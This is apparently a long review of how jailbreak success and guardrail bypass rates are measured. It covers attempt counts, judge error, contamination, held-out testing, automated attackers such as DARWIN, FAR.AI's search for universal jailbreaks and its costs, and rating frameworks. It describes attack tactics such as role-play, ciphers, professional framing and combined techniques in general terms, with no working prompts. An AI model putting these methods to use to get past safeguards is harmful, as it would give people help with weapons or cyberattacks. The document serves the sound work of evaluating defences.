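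The number of attempts allowed can decide which attack ranks higher. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test on Vicuna-7B, repeated rewriting beat nested fiction by 32 percentage points. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request, which also meant cutting rewriting from five separate searches to one, rewriting trailed by 50 points.

Extra attempts can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 undisguised requests from a published comparison, sampling 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of the 17 attacks in the original comparison scored 88%, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack should at least succeed more often than undisguised requests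 given the same number of tries.

The second condition fails if the requests aren't harmful or the judge is inaccurate. Some of those 160 requests asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the 160 were about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues thought an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one of those cases.

Using the same judge for every system doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers to half of the attacks, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But it flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless answers from one system, and 76% and 16% from the other. The reported success rates are therefore 60% and 46%, instead of 50% for both. This can happen in practice. They cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1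 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

These objections apply to comparisons. A single verified harmful answer still proves that an attack can work, even if the test measured its success rate poorly. Comparisons within one study are reasonable if every system faces the same requests and the same number of attempts, and the judge's error rates are similar across systems.

### What a report has to state

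Bin Safi proposes eight items that every report of a jailbreak rate should include, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's performance separately for each system and attack. Combined with the points about clustering, their advice gives this list:

- the definition of harm, the source of the requests and any filtering of them
- the version and settings of the system, including any separate guardrails
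- the number of attempts and turns per request, and how they combine into one result
- the success rate of the plain requests with the same number of attempts
- the judge's exact version and full instructions, and how many times it scored each answer
- the judge's error rates against human labels, for each system and attack
- the number of answers in each category, such as refusal, evasion and compliance
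- the treatment of garbled or harmless answers, and any rule that changed after labelling began
- the number of seeds and of attacks per seed, with intervals calculated by resampling seeds

Rules for borderline answers can matter as much as the choice of system. In Bin Safi's study, some models responded to a request about stealing card data by explaining how to protect it. Labelling such answers evasive instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. Together with two other decisions made after labelling, this raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the share of compliant answers barely changed, from 21.8% to 22.0%. If a paper counted every non-refusal as a success, these decisions would make a model look much more vulnerable even though its answers were the same.

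## Do results on a published set hold for new attacks?

A bypass rate measures how often one collection of attacks got through a guardrail. Publishing the collection lets other people repeat the test, but it also makes later scores harder to trust. Developers gather training data from the web and public datasets, so the published prompts can end up in the data for the next guardrail. Developers can also train specifically against the tactics in the set. Meanwhile, attackers move on to tactics the set doesn't include. A guardrail's score on the set can therefore improve every year while its bypass rate against current attacks stays the same.

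### Three reasons for a lower score on new attacks

Suppose a published set includes a story in which a retired baker called Rosa recites a lemon cake recipe. A guardrail that has memorised this prompt will catch it but may miss the same story about a baker called Carl. When test prompts appear in training data, researchers call it contamination.

A guardrail that has learned the tactic will catch both stories but may still miss a request written in cipher. If it does, its score on the set is accurate for baker stories but too high for other attacks.

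The new attacks may also be harder for every guardrail. If attackers switch from stories to long business documents, bypass rates may rise even for a guardrail whose developer never saw the published set. Statisticians call such a change in the data "distribution shift."

Testers can partly separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If they reword the published attacks but keep the requests and tactics, a fall in the score points to memorised wording. Bassani and Sanchez saw something like this when they reworded a published role-play template and Llama Guard 3 missed several times as many prompts.

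If the testers apply new tactics to the same requests, the reason for a fall in the catch rate is less clear, because the new tactics may be harder to catch. A guardrail released before the published set can serve as a control. Suppose it catches 70% of the published attacks and 65% of the new ones, while a recent guardrail catches 90% and 60%. The new attacks look about 5 points harder, so difficulty leaves about 25 points of the recent guardrail's 30-point fall unexplained.

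### Public and newly written prompts

In November 2025 Young compared the performance of ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a request as academic research or corporate security work.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell from 56.2% to 49.7%, the smallest drop among the nine models with published results for both groups. Young suggests that contamination may explain the drops, and concludes that developers should judge guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

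These accuracy figures count both harmful and harmless prompts, and the public group has a much larger share of harmless ones. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that allowed every prompt would score 38% on the public group and 7% on the new one. The 31-point drop would make it look worse at catching new attacks, although it catches none in either group.

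Young's totals make it possible to estimate the results for harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or 767. It was right about 49 of the 145 new prompts, and at most ten of those 49 were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful ones. The rest of the 767 must come from the 800 public harmful prompts. The same calculation for three other models gives these results, in percent:

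| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |

On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard's fall is still very large, but Llama Guard 3's 26-point fall disappears, because it caught about a fifth of those prompts in both groups. Young's claim that every model got substantially worse on new attacks therefore doesn't hold for catching harmful prompts.

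Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also did about equally well on both groups, catching roughly half of the harmful prompts. But it allowed only 65.7% of the harmless ones, and in some of its errors it answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict. The small gap between its results on the two groups is therefore not a reason to choose it.

Young's table of sources also contains an error, since its rows add up to 1,545 prompts but the stated total is 1,445. The extra 100 are all in the harmless column. The published accuracies fit the smaller total, so the error probably doesn't affect the estimates above, but readers can't tell which harmless prompts the test used.

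### What the new prompts can show

Some of the new prompts look harmless, such as a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and another about how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. Young counts both as attacks, so a guard loses points for allowing them, though many people would say it was right to do so. The study reports very high agreement on the labels (0.89), but labellers who share a strict definition can agree closely on labels that other people would reject.

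Doubtful labels probably explain part of Qwen3Guard's fall, but are unlikely to explain all of it. If the guard really catches 90% of harmful prompts and allows all harmless ones, the 39 to 49 prompts it caught would mean that only 43 to 54 of the 135 were truly harmful. At least 81 labels would have to be wrong.

The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style. JailbreakBench's public prompts are mostly open requests for something harmful, such as a phishing email, while the new prompts tend to include a plausible professional reason. Such prompts might be harder for every guard to catch, whatever its training data. Young wrote the new prompts with particular weaknesses in mind and acknowledges that this could bias them towards attacks likely to succeed.

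The study therefore doesn't establish contamination, as Young says in its limitations. A better test would add newly written requests as open as JailbreakBench's. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of those too, memorised prompts couldn't be the main cause of its fall, but if it caught far fewer, contamination would be much more likely. The sample is also small, but the margin of error for the new prompts, about 8 points, is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result.

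### Classifiers with known training data

Young couldn't know what each developer had used for training. Researchers who train their own classifiers can decide what to leave out.

An early example is the work of Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. Their workshop paper covered 18 defences, and the 2025 version by Zizzo and colleagues covers 15. They trained several simple classifiers on one group of datasets, then tested them on unused prompts from that group and on a second group that had played no part in training. This is the share of attacks that each classifier caught:

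| Classifier | Familiar datasets | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| Random forest | 61.8% | 39.6% |

The first three are small language models, and the random forest classifies prompts only by the words they contain. All four caught fewer attacks from unfamiliar datasets, and false positives rose. DeBERTa's detection fell only modestly, but it wrongly blocked about 0.4% of familiar harmless prompts and 2.9% of unfamiliar ones, a sevenfold rise.

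Results for other defences in the same test show how much the attacks themselves differed. Zizzo and colleagues hadn't trained ProtectAI's detector or Meta's Llama-Guard 2, so the division into familiar and unfamiliar datasets doesn't apply to them. Yet ProtectAI's detector caught 21.7% of attacks in the first group and 55.1% in the second, while Llama-Guard 2 went from 73.3% to 49.7%. Lack of familiarity may well have caused BERT's 17-point fall, but both of these changes were larger, so this comparison can't confirm it.

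### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A stronger design tests the classifier on the same dataset twice, once with other prompts from that dataset in its training data and once without. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and harmless text. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations.

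In the usual test, researchers shuffle all the prompts together, train on most of them and test on the rest. Fomin compared this with a procedure called leave-one-dataset-out:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train a probe on all the others.
3. Test the probe on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn.

With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the usual test gave an AUROC of 0.996 and leave-one-dataset-out gave 0.912. The probe therefore ranked a harmless prompt above an attack in 0.4% of pairs on the usual test and 8.8% on leave-one-dataset-out. Across the four language models in the main experiment, the difference in AUROC between the two tests ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

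Results varied widely between datasets. These are accuracies in percent for some of the datasets with an official test portion, though the two columns use different samples from each dataset:

| Dataset | Same dataset in training | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (half attacks) | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Enron (harmless business email) | 99.2 | 82.6 |
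| SafeGuard (30% attacks) | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The Enron dataset contains no attacks, so every email the probe flags is a false positive. The probe flagged fewer than 1% of the emails when its training data included similar ones and about 17% when it did not. A company that relied on the first figure could end up with a guardrail that blocks about one in six ordinary emails.

This is probably because a probe can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so the source of a prompt from any of these determines its label. Fomin trained a second probe to identify the source dataset from the same activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time.

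Shortcuts of this kind are hard to remove. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, and none improved accuracy on left-out datasets by more than 0.7 points. Removing 14 features identified as shortcuts also barely changed the results, so Fomin doesn't claim that those shortcuts caused the gap.

### A new dataset may contain familiar attacks

Leaving a dataset out of the training data doesn't necessarily leave out its tactics or topics. Fomin also set aside whole categories of attack. The probes caught 71.1% of the open harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when only one of the two datasets was missing from the training data, and 44.6% when both were missing. The two datasets contain similar requests, so training on one helps the probes catch requests in the other.

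Memorised copies can't explain that 26-point difference, because Fomin's search for duplicates found no malicious prompt in more than one dataset. Training on similar requests was enough to raise the score. For the jailbreak datasets, leaving out the whole category changed the score by only one point (70.8% compared with 69.8%). A tester therefore has to check how similar the remaining data are to a test set before calling it unfamiliar.

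Most of Fomin's evidence comes from probes trained for the study, so it doesn't show how much worse a commercial guardrail would do on new attacks. For some models, the scores on left-out datasets may also be slightly too high, because Fomin chose which layer to read partly by accuracy on those same datasets. The study also used only existing attacks, and Fomin warns that a classifier with a small gap may still fail against someone who designs attacks to evade it.

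### Renewing the attacks automatically

Testers can keep making new attacks instead of protecting an old set. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. An automated attacker adds to its collection of disguises and tries them on the current guardrail. The system then trains the guardrail on the new examples and repeats the cycle.

Qi and colleagues report three measures:

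- Unsafe recall is one minus the miss rate or bypass rate.
- Benign pass rate is one minus the false positive rate.
- Attack success rate, for a guardrail, is the share of requests for which at least one disguised version gets through within the allowed number of tries. A separate model checks that the disguised version still makes the original request.

Unlike the attack success rate used elsewhere for whole systems, the third measure doesn't require a model to produce a harmful answer. Its results also differ greatly from unsafe recall. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.2% of HarmBench's prompts as published, but when the automated attacker could make up to 60 tries at each request, 99.7% of the requests got through. With a second judge model, the figure was 99.2%, so the result doesn't depend on one judge.

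DARWIN-Guard, the system's own guardrail, started as a copy of Qwen3Guard and was trained for 20 rounds of 500 examples. Each round had 50 harmful and 450 harmless examples, with half of each kind disguised. Average unsafe recall on nine public benchmarks was 84.7% for Qwen3Guard and 95.0% for DARWIN-Guard.

Training on disguised harmless prompts reduced false positives. DARWIN-Guard allowed 80.0% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which cover sensitive topics, compared with 59.0% for a version whose harmless training prompts were all undisguised.

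Qi and colleagues tested whether renewing the attacks during training helped by training another version on the same number of examples, all from a fixed set of the final attacker's attacks. Its average recall was 89.6%, so about half of the improvement over Qwen3Guard did not require renewing the attacks. The benchmarks are public and the attacker draws on public sources, so some of the benchmarks' tactics may have appeared in training.

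A test on held-out tactics avoids much of this problem. The researchers set aside several families of attack, combined 30 disguises from those families with 100 harmful requests, and kept the resulting prompts fixed. An early version of DARWIN-Guard let through 54% of them, and the final version let through 26%. When the attacker used in training never expanded its collection of attacks, the final version let through 49%. Training on a growing variety of attacks therefore helped with unfamiliar ones.

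The researchers chose the reserved families themselves, and "unfamiliar" means only that they left those families out of their own training. Qwen3Guard's original training could have included similar attacks. The 26% rate is also for fixed prompts, so it isn't comparable with the 99.7% rate, which allowed up to 60 tries.

### Hidden sets, held-out tactics and renewal

Of the three remedies, a hidden test set is the best for comparing results over time, because the prompts stay the same and developers can't easily train on them. But even if a set from 2024 never leaks, it contains only tactics from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't test guardrails against newer ones.

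A hidden test set also offers less protection the more it is used. To test a guardrail that runs on its developer's servers, a tester has to send the prompts there, and the developer may keep them. Even without seeing the prompts, a developer who receives a score for every version can choose the one that scores best. Suppose 20 equally good versions each have a true bypass rate of 30%, and the hidden set has 400 independent attacks. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 26% on average, an apparent improvement of 4 points that is due to chance. Limiting the number of tests, or using a fresh set for the final score, reduces this problem.

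Holding out whole tactics from training gives more direct evidence about unfamiliar attacks, but only the people who train the guardrail can do it. A buyer can't remove role-play attacks, for example, from a finished product's training data. The method also takes a separate training run for each tactic held out. Each run took Fomin minutes with simple probes, but the runs could be very expensive with a large guard model. And the results describe classifiers trained on less data than the one the company will sell.

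Scores are also hard to compare over time. A developer who leaves ciphers out of the training data one year will probably want to include them for the next product, and ciphers then can't be used to test unfamiliar attacks. Leaving out a different tactic changes the test. Even if the same tactic is left out, the score can rise because the developer has added similar attacks to the rest of the training data.

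Regular renewal deals best with both memorised prompts and new tactics, but it breaks the comparison between years. For example, the resilience gaps in versions 0.5 and 1.0 of MLCommons' benchmark aren't comparable. Testers can restore the comparison by keeping the old attacks and the old guardrail, then testing every combination. Suppose the lemon cake company does this and finds these bypass rates:

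| | 2025 attacks | 2026 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 guardrail | 30% | 50% |
| 2026 guardrail | 10% | 35% |

The new guardrail stops more attacks from both years, but the 2026 attacks are harder. If the company tested each guardrail only on its own year's attacks, it would see the share that got through rise from 30% to 35% and wrongly conclude that its guardrail had got worse. If the 2025 attacks are public, part of the 20-point improvement on them may come from training on the set. The 15-point improvement on the 2026 attacks is better evidence of progress, provided that the developer hadn't seen them and the testers hadn't selected them for their success against either guardrail.

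Qi and colleagues ran saved versions of their attacker against saved versions of their guardrail. One later attacker succeeded on 84% of requests against an early guardrail, while later guardrails resisted earlier attackers better. An outside tester can do the same with guardrails that people can download. With a hosted service, this works only while the provider keeps the old version running.

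## What does a bypass rate say about an attacker who keeps trying?

Even on an up-to-date test set, the bypass rate is an average over the attacks in the set. An attacker who keeps trying needs only one attack to work, so a low bypass rate can still mean a high chance that the attacker gets through.

Suppose a guardrail lets through 2% of attacks and an attacker sends 50. If every attack has the same 2% chance and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

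1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 64%

The chance of at least one bypass passes 50% at the 35th attempt and 95% at the 149th. A patient person could send that many prompts in a few days, and a program could do it in minutes.

### Real attempts aren't independent

The same 2% can lead to very different results after 50 attempts:

| What lies behind the 2% | Chance of success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 2% chance | 64% |
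| Half of all requests have a 4% chance per attempt, the rest none | 44% |
| 2% of requests always get through, the rest never | 2% |
| The chance starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 points with each attempt | 97% |
| The company closes the account after ten attempts | 18% |

In the second and third rows, some requests are harder to get past the guardrail than others. If the average stays at 2%, these differences always bring the chance of getting through below 64%, because more attempts don't help with a request that never gets through. Using similar attempts also lowers the chance, because a guardrail that recognises one role-play about a retired baker will probably recognise the next 20.

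An attacker who learns from refusals can do much better than 64%, either within one conversation or over many separate attempts. Qi and colleagues' automated attacker used separate attempts and got nearly every request through within 60 tries.

The company can also respond by closing an account after repeated blocks, or by updating the guardrail while the attacker is still searching. A test on a fixed set leaves out both the attacker's learning and the company's response, so its average bypass rate can't show which matters more.

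### Four summaries of the same test

Suppose the lemon cake company tests two guardrails with 800 attacks, made by combining each of 100 seeds with each of eight tactics. Each guardrail lets 16 attacks through. On guardrail A, all 16 use role-play, while on guardrail B, they come from two seeds that get through with every tactic. Each attempt costs the attacker ten cents.

| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
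|---|---|---|
| Average bypass rate | 2% | 2% |
| Bypass rate of the best tactic | 16% | 2% |
| Seeds that get through with at least one tactic | 16% | 2% |
| Average cost to first success, best tactic and random seeds | $0.63 | $5.00 |

The average hides a large difference. An attacker who knows that role-play works on guardrail A can ignore the other seven tactics, which only lower the average bypass rate. Weak tactics also lower the average in MLCommons' benchmark.

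The measured rate of the best tactic tends to be too high because the tester picks that tactic after seeing the results. If all eight tactics had a true rate of 2%, the best of them would still score about 4% on 100 seeds by luck. Retesting the chosen tactic on new seeds removes this bias.

The share of seeds that get through with at least one tactic measures how often an attacker who tries the whole list succeeds. Adding tactics can raise this share but can't lower it, so a fair comparison of two guardrails requires the same list.

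Cost to first success depends on what the attacker wants. For guardrail B, $5.00 is the cost of getting one forbidden recipe, but the attacker can't choose which one. Someone who wants a particular recipe has only a 2% chance that it is one of the two that get through, and more attempts with the same tactics won't change that.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. An attacker who finds one can reuse it without searching again, or share it.

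*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how many universal jailbreaks a simple search finds and what the search costs. The study, done for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested the leading models of four companies in June and July 2026. All four companies have since released newer models.

The researchers collected 67 techniques. They adapted most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums, and developed a few themselves. Some techniques carry the harmful request, while others add a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500 without tailoring them to any model.

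The test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half stated a harmful purpose openly. The other half were technical requests with no stated purpose, and outside experts reviewed these to make sure they had little legitimate use.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers narrowed them down separately for each model and domain:

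1. They tried each attack on eight requests and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests, and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75%.

An attack counted as working only if three automated checks agreed that the answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details on a rubric. These are the numbers of attacks that were universal in at least one domain:

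| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The expert's results show how much knowledge helps an attacker. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker drawing from the expert's list would therefore need one or two tries on average to find a universal attack on Grok, compared with about 16 from the random list.

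The 448 attacks on Grok represent fewer than 448 separate weaknesses, though, because the expert used the same proven techniques in many combinations. A fix for one technique might stop dozens of attacks. The expert's attacks also worked best on the same models and domains as the random attacks. Timm and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise mostly made attacks on the same weak points more effective.

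Repeating a request rarely worked on its own. When the researchers sent each request ten times without disguise, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

### What the $58 means

Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain cost $58 on average. FAR.AI's announcement of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

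The figure also depends on how one imagines the attacker. Timm and colleagues break the cost down roughly as follows:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate attack × candidates tried before one succeeds

For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI published three different costs:

- $24 is what the researchers spent on random search in that domain, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found.
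- $206 is the estimate for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. It also allows for near-duplicates among the successful attacks.
- $954 is the estimate for an attacker who skips the quick screen and runs the full test on every candidate.

The highest figure is 40 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model and the same requests. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second cheapest under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

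All the estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They leave out the work of building those tools and replacing accounts that a provider closes. On the other hand, an attacker who finds a working jailbreak on a forum doesn't need to run the search.

### What zero in 1,500 shows

Finding no universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists, but it does limit how common they can be. If a share r of attacks were universal, the chance that n randomly drawn attacks would all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the value of r at which this chance falls to 5% as the upper limit:

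upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

For 1,500 attacks the limit is 0.2%. However, only 1,000 of FAR.AI's attacks were drawn at random, and one expert chose the other 500. The 0.2% therefore applies only to attacks drawn from the same mixture, with a third chosen by that expert. For the random attacks alone, the limit is 0.3%, which would still allow up to 300,000 successful attacks among 100 million combinations.

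The $14,200 comes from the same kind of calculation. Timm and colleagues interpret it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. But a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try, so it is better read as a lower limit on the *average* cost. The figure is also $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the search also found nothing. It reflects the size of the search, so it can't be used to rank the models that withstood it.

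Errors by the automated judge could hide some jailbreaks. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the judge missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, even an attack that worked on every request would score only 76% on average, barely above the 75% threshold. An attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count as a jailbreak.

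The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, so a perfect attack would score about 67%. That could help explain why none of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. But the judge passed ten biology attacks on the older Grok 4.3, so its misses can't be spread evenly over all attacks. Filters could also explain the result. Those on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 rejected between 81% and 100% of plain biology requests before the model generated anything, but none of the plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks.

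Judge errors are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. People checked 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful attacks.

The zeros also don't cover narrower attacks. A jailbreak that works on 40% of requests fails FAR.AI's test, but it may be enough for someone with a single question. The researchers left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target, because running them on this scale would have cost too much. Published defences have generally proved much easier to get past in adaptive testing than their results on fixed attacks suggest.

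### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI used the same collection of techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer's safeguards must keep any known or easily found version of these attacks from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

Timm and colleagues argue that this is a fair minimum because several companies already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. They recommend several independent layers of defence, since one layer may catch an attack that another misses. These include filters on prompts and answers, and monitors for the model's reasoning or internal activations.

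Failing the standard demonstrates a weakness, but a model that passes has withstood only the kinds of attack the standard includes. Timm and colleagues expect to add more in later versions.

### Thousands of hours of human attacks

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen prompts and answers, have been tested against a fixed set of attacks and against human attackers. The fixed set had 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and 4.4% of them succeeded with the classifiers in place, according to Business Standard.

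That 4.4%, or 440 successful prompts, doesn't show whether a universal jailbreak exists. Suppose the 10,000 prompts came from 100 attacks on 100 requests. The 440 successes could include four attacks that work on every request, or each attack could work on only four or five requests. Both cases give the same bypass rate, but the first is far more useful to an attacker.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how people spent thousands of hours searching for universal jailbreaks. Unlike a fixed test set, a person can drop a tactic that isn't working or combine two that almost worked. The paper's grading instructions are also strict, requiring a useful answer to cover a minimum number of the topics on a rubric and use them in the right context.

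Hours measure effort, much as dollars do in FAR.AI's test. Suppose red teamers work for 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at a steady rate, the same rule of three gives an average of at least 1,000 hours per discovery. But the rate is unlikely to be steady, because people get better with practice. Experts also get more done in an hour than beginners. A result in hours therefore needs a description of who the attackers were and what they knew about the defence.

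Anthropic first deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that also uses probes to read the model's internal activations. People again tried to break it, with support from the security company HackerOne. British and American government institutes and FAR.AI also attacked versions of it.

FAR.AI had therefore helped test Anthropic's defences before ranking the company, which may have given Anthropic an early chance to fix some of the weaknesses that the leaderboard covers. FAR.AI's researchers don't treat the zeros as proof of security either. Citing recent tests by their own team and others, Timm and colleagues describe the current safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI as "still imperfect", though much more robust than earlier versions.

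### One attempt or fifteen

Published bypass rates can allow attackers different numbers of attempts. In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. For chemical and biological misuse, it gives the chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt, which can be a single message or a conversation. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chance is 5.7% on chemical requests and 6.2% on biological ones, and for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% on chemical requests.

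The tracker's rates for prompt injection cover up to 15 attacks. iAfrica reports rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. If the attacks were independent, those rates would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attack.

With 15 independent attempts, a 5.7% success rate would become a 59% chance of at least one success, so a reader who saw 5.7% next to 2.3% might wrongly think the two risks were similar. The real figure is probably lower than 59%, because some chemical requests are harder to get through than others, but it could be higher if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Publishing the success rate after one, five, 15 and 50 attempts would show how quickly they weaken, without assuming that attempts are independent.

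Gray Swan keeps its test items private and draws its attacks from public competitions. In one competition, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 people launched more than 272,000 prompt injection attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. If the attacks were split equally, each model faced about 21,000, and even a model with a 99.99% chance of stopping each one independently would have had an 88% chance of failing at least once. The number of attacks each model withstood is therefore more informative than whether it ever failed.

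### Rating jailbreaks by severity and likelihood

A bypass rate weights all successful attacks equally. Getting the lemon cake company's chatbot to reveal a recipe printed on every bag of flour counts as much as getting it to reveal the secret recipe for the company's best-selling cake.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and rates how serious each one is and how likely people are to use it. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it has four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

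| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Close to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by a skilled person | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

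The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how much the other scores can change the rating.

The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic gave a hypothetical example in July 2026, using a similar draft scale of its own. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, in December 2021 would score highly because no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak with the same result today would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. Ratings should therefore be reported with a date, just as bypass rates should be reported with a model version.

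The framework rates only jailbreaks that someone has already found, and none of the four components is a success rate. The rating helps a company decide which known jailbreak to fix first, but the company could have one critical jailbreak on record and hundreds more that nobody has discovered. Measures like FAR.AI's are better for estimating how many remain and how hard they are to find, and they could also help score ease of discovery.

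The draft is open for comments until December 21, 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Biology also lacks an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI.

### A proof about every guardrail

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every attack. The paper adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, the US standards institute, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in 2026.

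The main proof concerns a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many shorter programs, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
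3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some forbidden prompt. A simple program could then go through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
4. This program consists of some fixed code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no such program can output.

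The contradiction means the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true for infinitely many prompts. Vassilev concludes that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof alone. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that can produce a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without computing that length. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a finite rule, and no attack gets past it. To rule out perfect guardrails, the argument would need a further condition, such as requiring the guardrail to also allow harmless prompts.

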